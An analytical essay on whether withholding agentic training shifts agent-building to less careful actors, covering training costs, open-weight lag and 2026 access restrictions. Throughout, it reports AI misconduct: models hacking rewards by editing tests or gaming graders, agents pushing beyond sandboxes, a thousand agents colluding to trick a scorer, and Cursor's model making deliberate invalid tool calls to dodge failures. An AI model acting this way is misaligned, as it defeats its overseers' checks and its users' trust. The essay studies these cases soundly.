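# Whether withholding agentic training from released models shifts agent-building to less careful actors

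## What is withheld, and what the two sides claim

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. A developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Training happens in stages, and a developer can release a model before the final stage, which teaches it to work as an agent. An agent pursues a task on its own over many steps, running programs, searching the web and editing files, whereas a chatbot without this training answers a question and waits for the next.

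Some people who worry about AI agents would like developers to release models without agentic training. Critics reply that others will then add it less carefully, and that the original developer's safety work on agents will never reach the people who use the resulting agents. The leading developers currently include this training. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026), an essay that collects their announcements and job listings, shows them training successive models to keep going for longer and to split work among several agents.

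### How a model is made

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict each small piece of an enormous body of text from the pieces before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more likely. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in ordinary text.

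Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This training gives the model its conversational manner and makes it refuse some requests. A typical example is short, with one request and one answer.

The next stage is agentic training, which teaches a model, mostly by reinforcement learning, to complete tasks of many steps using tools. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and the developer's software strengthens whatever earned a reward. A typical task is to fix a bug in a large program. The model issues a command, receives the result, issues another, and so on until it stops. A grading program then runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. If τ is one whole attempt and R(τ) is its grade, training adjusts the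 model's weights to raise the expected value of R(τ) over many attempts. R is here an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the task succeeded.

The tasks that matter most in this dispute are long-horizon ones, which need many dependent actions over hours or days. They are a separate skill because errors compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Gains in reliability too small to notice in conversation can therefore decide whether an agent is usable. Agentic training provides such gains and also teaches a model to catch and repair its own errors, which this calculation leaves out.

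Outcome rewards have a well-known weakness called reward hacking, in which a model earns the training reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if the model edits the tests so that they pass, the grader returns 1, as it would for an honest repair, and training then makes both behaviours more likely. Developers try to counter this and related faults with safety-oriented agent training, which teaches an agent to refuse harmful tasks, stay within its authorisation and not cheat its tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a benchmark of impossible coding tasks on which the right response is to give up and say so, and it changed its rewards, training environments and feedback to discourage cheating. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* also cites a later Anthropic result, in which a short written instruction against hacking cut the rate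 for Claude Opus 4.1 from 52% to 18%. This later result supports both sides of the dispute, because it confirms that careful handling makes a large difference, but anyone can write such an instruction for free.

The same essay gives a fair idea of what the cautious side would like to withhold. OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox (the sealed computer environment in which they work), whereas a newer model trained for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR, which evaluates AI systems, agents stuck on impossible tasks had found an unsanctioned message board, where more than a thousand of them worked together to trick the scorer. The developers had deliberately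 trained for persistence and coordination.

Withholding means releasing a model without agentic training, and therefore without safety-oriented agent training. A developer can hardly teach a model to stay within its authorisation ten hours into a task if the model never attempts such tasks in training. The model keeps the refusals it learned during instruction tuning, but it learned them from short exchanges.

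Whether training counts as agentic is partly a matter of degree. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers rewards outcomes, but it involves no tools and no long chain of actions. A commenter on the forum announcement of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when the training signal depends more on outcomes, when those outcomes are further off, when the feedback loop between system and world is tighter, and when more of the world lies between the model and the result. Training a system for years on a company's share price would rank at the top. The commenter places the reinforcement learning of current language models many steps below that, and objectives that depend only on the model's outputs at the bottom. On this view, withholding agentic training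 moves a model down the ranking, and a developer has to decide how far down to go.

### Three forms of release

In this dispute, a third party is anyone, other than the original developer, who builds an agent or trains a released model further. How much a third party can add depends on the form in which the developer releases the model.

When a developer offers only prompting access, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers send it text. Third parties cannot access the weights, but they can build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The developer can monitor the traffic and close accounts. Customers can still technically save the outputs and use them to train another model, though the terms of service may forbid it.

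Fine-tuning access goes further, letting the customer supply training data that the developer's machines use to adjust a private copy of the model. A service that accepts pairs of prompts and answers lets the customer teach the model by example, such as from recordings of another agent at work. Reinforcement learning on long tasks requires a service that also accepts tools and a grader. The developer can still inspect the data, but that is a weak filter. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ten harmful examples, at very little cost, led ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to comply with most harmful prompts, and that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. These results come from chat models that are now old, and they show how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, not how easily it adds the skills of an agent.

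An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A third party can add anything it can afford, including full agentic training, and can remove anything the developer put in. The developer cannot monitor use or recall the file. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay that favors openness and criticizes proposals to regulate advanced models, argues that whoever holds the full model has far more power than someone who reaches it through a restricted service.

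### The displacement argument

The critics' case against withholding rests on four premises.

1. *Demand.* People who wanted agents still want them after the developer declines to supply one.
2. *Supply.* Third parties can provide the missing training, or a scaffold that does the same job.
3. *Care.* Those third parties are less careful than the developer would have been.
4. *Reach.* Had the developer trained the agent itself, its safety-oriented agent training would have reached these users and lasted.

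If all four hold, withholding leaves the world with roughly as many agents as before, and worse ones.

No single published work appears to state the whole argument. Different people hold its parts, and they have not endorsed the combination. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, put the premise about demand most bluntly when he said that until recently the biggest practical objection to Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic AI was that the world wants agents. Bengio has since extended the design. The objection has force because taking the human out of the loop is often profitable. A reader replying to an earlier defence of non-agentic AI gave the example of high-frequency trading, where requiring a human to approve each action would slow the firm down.

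Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals. Even though they advocate this design, they concede that bad actors could turn it into an unguarded agent. A bad actor could ask the system how to achieve some goal, do what it suggests, report what happened, and ask again. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose technical guardrails, security around the system's use, and laws. A developer can impose guardrails and security on its own service, but both become much less effective once the weights are public.

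There is less support for the premise that the people who fill the gap would be less careful. Bengio and colleagues hold that a less cautious developer, for instance one under competitive pressure, runs a greater risk of losing control of the system. This explains why carelessness would matter, but it doesn't address the empirical questions of whether those people are more careless and whether a developer's safety training would have lasted once they had the model.

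### The reply

Defenders of withholding mainly want to limit the supply of capable agents. Their case depends on how much compute, data, skill and time a third party would need to do the withheld training itself. Reinforcement learning on long tasks requires thousands of realistic tasks, each with a grader that is hard to fool, and enough machines to run a great many attempts. An eight-hour attempt may produce only a single pass or fail. If the requirements are high enough, some third parties give up, some settle for an agent that can manage only short tasks, and some finish a year later than they otherwise would. Defenders count each of these outcomes as a gain, but the value of delay is the most contested. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that neglecting work on agents leaves easy improvements that others can make quickly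 later.

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), by Steven Byrnes, gives an early version of the reply. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Byrnes reasoned that if developers build agents, even well-behaved ones, a rogue employee only has to remove the restraints, whereas if they stop at oracles, a technological barrier separates the systems in use from the most dangerous ones. He thought the barrier was "probably not that high", though higher than the alternatives, and allowed that it might not exist. He also argued that a rule confining AI to text on a screen is simple enough for outside auditors to check, and simpler than any rule about how restrained an agent must be. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post no longer reflected his thinking, though the argument can stand without his endorsement.

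### The dispute in miniature

In January 2023, the machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger argued in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, that researchers should not aim to build an "AI CEO" and should concentrate on simpler behaviour that people can competently judge. He also warned against the reasoning that "if we don't, someone else will". He thought this holds only up to tipping points, past which one actor's choice has a large effect on everyone's norms.

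The first commenter disagreed, arguing that a world that keeps building larger language models but avoids training them to act is unstable, because anyone who fine-tunes one can then cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought it would be better to stop building systems that capable. They did not object to a norm against using models for complicated work, but called it "actively counterproductive" to discourage research on aligning the systems that do such work. Krueger answered that the way a model is trained matters a great deal, and that without reinforcement learning or other methods that induce agency, "you probably don't get agents for a long time (if ever)".

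Ediz Ucar doubted this, arguing that simple scaffolding could turn a perfect oracle into an agent. The scaffold would connect the oracle to tools that affect the world, ask it for the best action towards a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Krueger replied that he had meant his "other training schemes" to include scaffolding that deliberately engineers an agent. This is a large concession, since a scaffold costs far less than a training run. Ucar then argued that if developers build powerful non-agentic systems, agents will follow shortly because someone will make them. Krueger did not disagree, writing that in that case you don't get agents for a long time, but "someone else does though".

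Ucar's argument depends heavily on the assumption of a perfect oracle. Real models make errors, and a loop compounds them unless the model can recover. Christiano observed in 2023 that AutoGPT, an early scaffold of this kind, had become popular before it worked in practice. Developers have since spent years training models to be persistent, which suggests that they did not find a loop sufficient for long tasks. Ucar may still be right about short tasks, or if the underlying model is much stronger.

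Neither writer discussed how careful the "someone else" would be, though the critics' conclusion depends on it. The claims about demand and supply alone show only that withholding is futile. To show that it does harm, critics must also establish the claims about care and reach.

Defenders of withholding can reject any of the argument's four premises, but what they gain depends on which one. If third parties are as careful as the developer, withholding has only moved the work elsewhere. If the developer's safety training would not have lasted, releasing a finished agent would have given everyone its skills with almost none of its restraints. Withholding then looks better, but only to the extent that the cost of replacing the withheld training deters people. A positive case for withholding therefore has to rest on demand or supply, by showing that withholding prevents, weakens or delays enough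 agents to make up for any extra harm done by those that are still built.

The form of release complicates the critics' case. Open weights let third parties add whatever training they can pay for, but also let them remove the developer's safety training. A prompting-only service keeps the safety training in place for every customer, but a third party who wants more than a scaffold must find a different model to train. A critic who objects to withholding agentic training from a prompting-only service must therefore also show that another model good enough to build on is already available.

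## Who would supply agents if the developer did not

A developer deciding whether to withhold agentic training has to compare the likely results of releasing a finished agent with those of releasing the same model without that training. Many of the agents that appear after a release without the training would have appeared anyway, so counting them can't replace this comparison.

A better starting point is the work the developer's own agent would have done. The developer can list the tasks its customers would have given the agent, note how difficult they are and when customers would have wanted them done, and consider what each kind of customer would do instead. It can test part of this before release by running rival agents on the same tasks. But it mostly has to guess how many customers would accept a worse agent or go back to doing the work by hand.

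The result also depends on how many developers withhold agentic training. Most leading agents run on three model families. If one owner withheld it, agent builders could still switch to the other two families, but they would lose that option if all three owners did.

### Four substitutes and the leakage rate

A customer who still wants an agent has four substitutes:

1. *A rival's agent-trained model.* In coding alone, Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules as competing products.
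2. *An agent-trained open-weight model.* The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, presented its GLM-5.2 of June 2026 as "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks".
3. *A scaffold around the released model.* The customer builds one, or a company serving the customer does.
4. *Further training of the released model.* A third party adds the agentic training that the developer left out.

Withholding agentic training causes new agent training only when others train the released model further. The commenter who warned Krueger that anyone could fine-tune a large model into something catastrophic had this in mind. Rival agents and open-weight agents exist whatever the developer decides, and most customers may simply switch to them. This still matters, because it gives those suppliers revenue for their next training run, but it doesn't create a new agent-builder.

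The leakage rate is the share of the withheld agent use that reappears as agents trained by others. Let W be the use that the developer's agent would have had, and let R, O and F be the parts of it that move to rival agents, to open-weight agents and to further-trained copies of the released model. The leakage rate is then

L = (R + O + F) / W

Scaffolds around the released model stay out of this sum because nobody has trained that model as an agent. They are still agent use, so a developer should estimate them separately. Suppose the withheld agent would have done 1,000 hours of work a month, and that the work divides as follows (the numbers are invented):

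| What happens to the work | Hours a month | Who did the agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a rival's agent | 500 | The rival, already |
| Moves to an open-weight agent | 120 | The open-weight developer, already |
| Moves to a scaffold around the released model | 100 | Nobody |
| Moves to a further-trained copy of the released model | 30 | A third party, because of the withholding |
| People do it themselves, or nobody does it | 250 | – |

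The leakage rate is (500 + 120 + 30) / 1,000, or 65%. Another 10% of the original use continues through scaffolds. New agent training accounts for only 3%, although those 30 hours could matter disproportionately if the people behind them are unusually reckless.

Any estimate of leakage needs a date, because leakage rises as other developers catch up. If the developer is ahead of everyone else, no other model can replace its own on the hardest tasks on release day. It could reasonably expect leakage of 40% in the first month and 80% after a year.

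Climate economics has a close parallel. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that don't, and economists call the resulting rise in foreign emissions carbon leakage. If emissions fall by 100 tonnes at home and rise by 20 tonnes abroad as a result, the leakage rate is 20%. Because this rate is measured in emissions, dirtier foreign factories raise it and can push it above 100%. The leakage rate for agents, by contrast, is based on use, so at a rate of 65% the replacement agents could be safer than the developer's or far more dangerous. Comparing their safety also requires the harm ratio, which is the expected harm per unit of use of a third party's agent divided by that of the developer's own.

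### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The fullest case that demand for agents would persist is a ten-year-old essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It considers a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which make predictions or recommendations and leave every action to a person. Gwern thought this arrangement was unstable for two reasons.

One reason others would supply agents is economic. The better the AI gets, the more it is slowed by having a person approve its actions. Suppose the AI's part of a job takes ten hours and the human checks take one. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job shrinks from eleven hours to two, and half of what remains is checking. However fast the AI becomes, the job can never take less than one hour. The person may also stop improving the result. Gwern estimates that from around 2007, mistakes by the human partners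 increasingly decided games of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Customers also mostly want a result, such as arriving somewhere, and only settle for advice about the route.

The other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem should learn more from the same resources. Gwern's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should at least match a tool.

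Gwern's argument has held up well as a claim about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that today's developers build agents because users want them. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Fortune describes the aim as a coding agent that could compete with the established ones. Gwern did allow that laws or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insisted that "the pressure will always be there". Even so, a rule can hold back such pressure for a long time.

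The argument is much weaker on supply, because a customer's wish for an agent doesn't provide the machines, tasks and graders needed to train one. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing power to train, and calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Defenders of withholding rely on these same difficulties. The argument does imply that an organisation already able to train agents has strong reasons to do so. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that it may be impossible to resist building agents, especially if several organisations are competing. This is a good reason to expect rival agents, but it gives little guidance on whether a smaller company would retrain a model that someone else had released without agentic training.

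The claim about intelligence has held up less well, which helps the critics of withholding. Language models acquired most of their knowledge in pretraining, which is closer to Gwern's picture of a tool than of an agent. Gwern has since remarked on how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could imitate agents after pretraining alone. If pretraining already provides most of what an agent needs, a developer that withholds agentic training leaves others comparatively little to add.

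### AutoGPT and the quick, poor substitute

AutoGPT shows how fast third parties can respond when a developer offers a capable model but no agent. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published it in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly as a conversational model. AutoGPT ran it in the kind of loop that Ucar described, with commands such as searching the web or editing a file. AutoGPT kept notes outside the model because GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once. Anyone with paid access to GPT-4 could run AutoGPT.

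It became very popular within weeks but was poor at finishing tasks. It tended to repeat steps, lose track of the goal and run up charges, which fits Christiano's observation that it became popular before it worked. Downloads are therefore a bad measure of the leakage rate, because many people tried to build agents from GPT-4 but far fewer got useful work from them.

Scaffolds have improved a great deal since then. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls a scaffold a "harness" and rates it as just as important as the model. This is good evidence that scaffolds matter, but most of the models in the harnesses he has in mind have had agentic training. A model without that training might gain much less from the same software, particularly on long-horizon tasks.

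### How far behind open-weight agents are

Open-weight agents are the only existing substitute that nobody can later switch off. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single capability index, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months.

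The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at cybersecurity. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

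The gap is larger on the long task, as one would expect if long-horizon skill is harder to copy, but AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on few tests. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long plan. It warns against extending its results beyond cybersecurity.

Later figures are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test in September 2026 and 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October. By then, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The figures come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap is widening.

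Measuring the lag in months can also understate how much a demanding customer would lose. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 had matched the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a joint evaluation by the two institutes found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

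For ordinary work, however, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A developer that withheld an agent of average ability would therefore immediately lose many customers to open-weight models. If its agent were the best available, open-weight models might be unable to handle the most difficult uses for about half a year.

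All these lags date from a period when the leading developers were selling agents. Other developers can train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. If the leaders stopped offering agents, other developers would have fewer recordings of successful long tasks to train on, and their lag in agent skills would probably grow, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

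### What happened when access stopped

For a clean test of leakage, a developer would have to release a strong model without agentic training, and someone would have to record where the would-be users went and what others trained. The leading developers all include agentic training, so the closest evidence comes from three occasions in 2026 when a developer or a government restricted access to a finished agent.

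In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected companies, under the name Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED at the time that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". OpenAI was faster. It privately released a cybersecurity model in mid-April, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a WIRED article from June. It also released GPT-5.5 to the public that month, and Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, cites AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's long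 simulated attacks.

Schneier adds that a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. That is weaker evidence, since a team repeating a published result already knows there is something to find.

A public substitute of similar strength therefore appeared within weeks. But OpenAI must have begun training GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, so the restriction did not cause its development. The episode supports the view that one leading developer's restraint achieves little when a rival is equally capable. Because Anthropic had fully trained Mythos Preview as an agent and supplied it to the Glasswing companies, the episode provides no evidence about how quickly others could replace agentic training that was missing from a model.

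On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic had no practical way to screen them out, so it switched both models off for everyone. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that access returned on July 1, after 19 days, with new safeguards.

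No one appears to have published a count of where the users went in the meantime. The easiest move was to another Anthropic model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) noted at the time. Anyone who made that move was still using a model with Anthropic's safety training, so this use did not shift to a less careful developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) claimed that the ability that had alarmed the government was widely available in other models, including GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, though outside security researchers made similar claims.

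Forecasts of how others would react conflict. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that countries which fear losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones, which would be a clear case of leakage. However, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* describes security experts' fear that other American developers would strip similar abilities from their own models to avoid punishment. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive quoted by WIRED, thought that competitors probably already had such abilities and were holding them back while they watched how the government treated Anthropic. If she was right, the restriction made rivals more cautious, at least for a while, and there was less leakage than their abilities alone would suggest.

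The suspension is a poor test of withholding agentic training because it cut off conversational use as well as agent work, customers had reason to expect the models back, and 19 days is too short for anyone to train a replacement.

A smaller dispute over Fable 5 is more encouraging for a developer that wants to withhold a capability. At launch, Anthropic sent requests that looked like distillation attempts to the older Opus 4.8 without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible but, according to the Stimson Center, kept the limit itself.

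Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers. On August 28, after SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Cursor's users could keep using the existing OpenAI models until the shutoff but would get no new ones, including GPT-6 Astra.

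IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that those users could still reach supported OpenAI models through Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and that the decision strengthened OpenAI's own agent, Codex. Some of the withdrawn use could therefore return to OpenAI.

Cursor is also the clearest case of a third party training its own agent. It already had its Composer models and was training another model with SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX said in June that this joint work had been under way for "the past few months", well before OpenAI's decision, so the cut can't have started the project, though it may have made it more urgent. OpenAI was also withdrawing finished agents from one distributor while selling them to everyone else, so Cursor never had to turn a model without agentic training into an agent.

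## What it costs others to add the missing training

A third party needs compute, data, skill and time to add agentic training to a model released without it. Cursor had the resources to do this, but it is a large company and it started from a model that was already an agent. A developer deciding whether to withhold agentic training needs to know how many others could add it starting from a model that is not an agent.

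A rough formula for the cost of an agent of quality q is

Cost(q) = H(q) + F(q) + n × c(q)

H is the cost of working out how to add the training, including staff, failed experiments and task environments (sandboxed computers, each with tools, a task and a grader). F is the cost of compute for the final training run, c is the cost of running the agent on one task, and n is the number of tasks it will do. Published figures mostly cover F. H can be much larger, but a third party avoids much of it once someone else has published a working recipe. Time has to be estimated separately, because a third party that takes a year ends up with an agent built on a year-old model.

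### The 1% estimate

The best-known figure supports the critics of withholding. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and found that the extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute that had gone into the original model.

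To compare techniques that help with different tasks, the survey converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is an estimate of how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those questions was therefore at least 20, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the model's original training. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

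Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, 1% of which would have been $500,000. They concluded that a wide range of people could improve the leading models. If agentic training were this cheap, withholding it would hardly deter anyone.

There are good reasons to doubt that Davidson and colleagues' estimates show how much it costs to add agentic training. The gains apply to particular tests, and learning to call a calculator doesn't make a model five or twenty times better in general. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate and left out the cost of labour. Above all, most of the tasks they covered end after one answer or a few uses of a tool.

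The only agent with a reported figure was LATS, a scaffold that needed no extra training. On short programming exercises, it was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. In the formula above, F is therefore zero and c is very large. That running cost may be acceptable to someone who needs an agent to succeed once, but it would be too expensive for a company that wants to run millions of tasks.

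### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, is a much better guide to what a competitive agent costs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Cursor built this specialised coding agent from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model with about a trillion parameters.

Cursor first compared three open-weight models on how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. It ignored their scores as agents because it had found that reinforcement learning can change those drastically. This supports the critics, since it suggests that a model's agentic skill at release is a poor guide to how good an agent others can make it. However, the developers of all three models had already trained them for agent work.

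Cursor next continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining, training it to predict the next word in a huge dataset of mostly code. It then extended the length of text the model could handle and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. In a trial on a smaller model, more continued pretraining led to higher rewards during later reinforcement learning.

Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in close imitations of real Cursor sessions, with the tools that the finished product would have. The model attempted each task several times so that its attempts could be compared during training. To make the sessions realistic, Cursor ran a duplicate of its product's servers. Its platform can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual machines in a single cluster. Few third parties have a coding product to copy, so their environments would probably be less realistic.

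Long tasks produce more text than the model can process at once. Cursor therefore had the model summarise its work whenever it ran short of space, then continue from the summary. The reward at the end applied to the summaries as well as the rest of the work, so training favoured summaries that kept the important details. AutoGPT's notes served the same purpose in 2023, but GPT-4 had not been trained in this way to write them.

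Cursor also rewarded the model for good coding style and clear communication, and penalised it for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Another penalty discouraged long deliberation on easy tasks but allowed it on hard ones.

Cursor gives the following scores, in per cent, with each developer's own figure in brackets where there is one:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
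|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Cursor's model scores far higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, and considerably higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, it scores only slightly higher if one accepts Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5. CursorBench may well be the most realistic of the three, since a typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests. But it is an internal test, and its tasks closely resemble those on which Cursor trained the model.

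The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a Cursor employee's statement that about a quarter of the training came from the base model and Cursor did the rest. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model's developer. This estimate is rough because the statement as reported refers to "pretraining" rather than to all compute.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May, from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's training accounted for 85% of the total compute, about 5.7 times as much as the base model's. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than Composer 2.

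Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement partly to 25 times as many synthetic tasks. One way to produce them is to take a working program with a large set of tests, have an agent delete a feature, and ask the model being trained to rebuild it. The existing tests then grade the result, so nobody has to write a grader.

Cursor also gave the model feedback on individual steps, because an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and a single grade at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the reminder changed the model's choice. It then trained the model to make the better choice without the reminder.

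Relative to the base model's compute cost, Cursor spent several hundred times the 1% that Davidson and colleagues had found typical. If the base model had cost $10 million in compute (an invented figure), 1% would be $100,000, and 5.7 times the base would be $57 million. But Cursor chose to spend this much to compete with the leading coding agents, and the total includes its continued pretraining. A worse agent would have cost less, and Cursor hasn't published how much each part of the spending improved the agent.

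At this level of spending, the released model hardly matters. It accounted for only 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, and Cursor's joint model with SpaceX's AI division is being trained from scratch with ten times as much compute. A company that can afford this doesn't need someone else's released model, so withholding agentic training from released models would do little to stop it.

Cursor did the work quickly, putting Composer 2 on sale on March 19, less than seven weeks after Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2.5 appeared in February. But Composer 2 was the third Composer model, so Cursor already had most of the training system, and the Composer 2 report lists more than 50 contributors. A company starting from nothing would need much longer.

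Cursor did not initially disclose that it had used Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder, this came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model. A developer that releases open weights therefore can't count on hearing about every agent that others build from them.

### Reward hacking and the cost of noticing it

Cursor's larger supply of synthetic tasks led to reward hacking. In one task that required rebuilding a deleted function, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a type checker, worked out its format and recovered the function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found and diagnosed these cases with what it calls agentic monitoring tools.

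*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two more cases. Cursor trains the model on live user sessions, which lets it issue an updated version about every five hours. It had been discarding any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make such calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the bad grade. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

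A third party that looks only at grades would miss behaviour like this. A trustworthy agent therefore costs more to build than one that merely scores well, because it also requires monitoring. Cursor had a commercial reason to catch these particular hacks because they made its product worse for customers.

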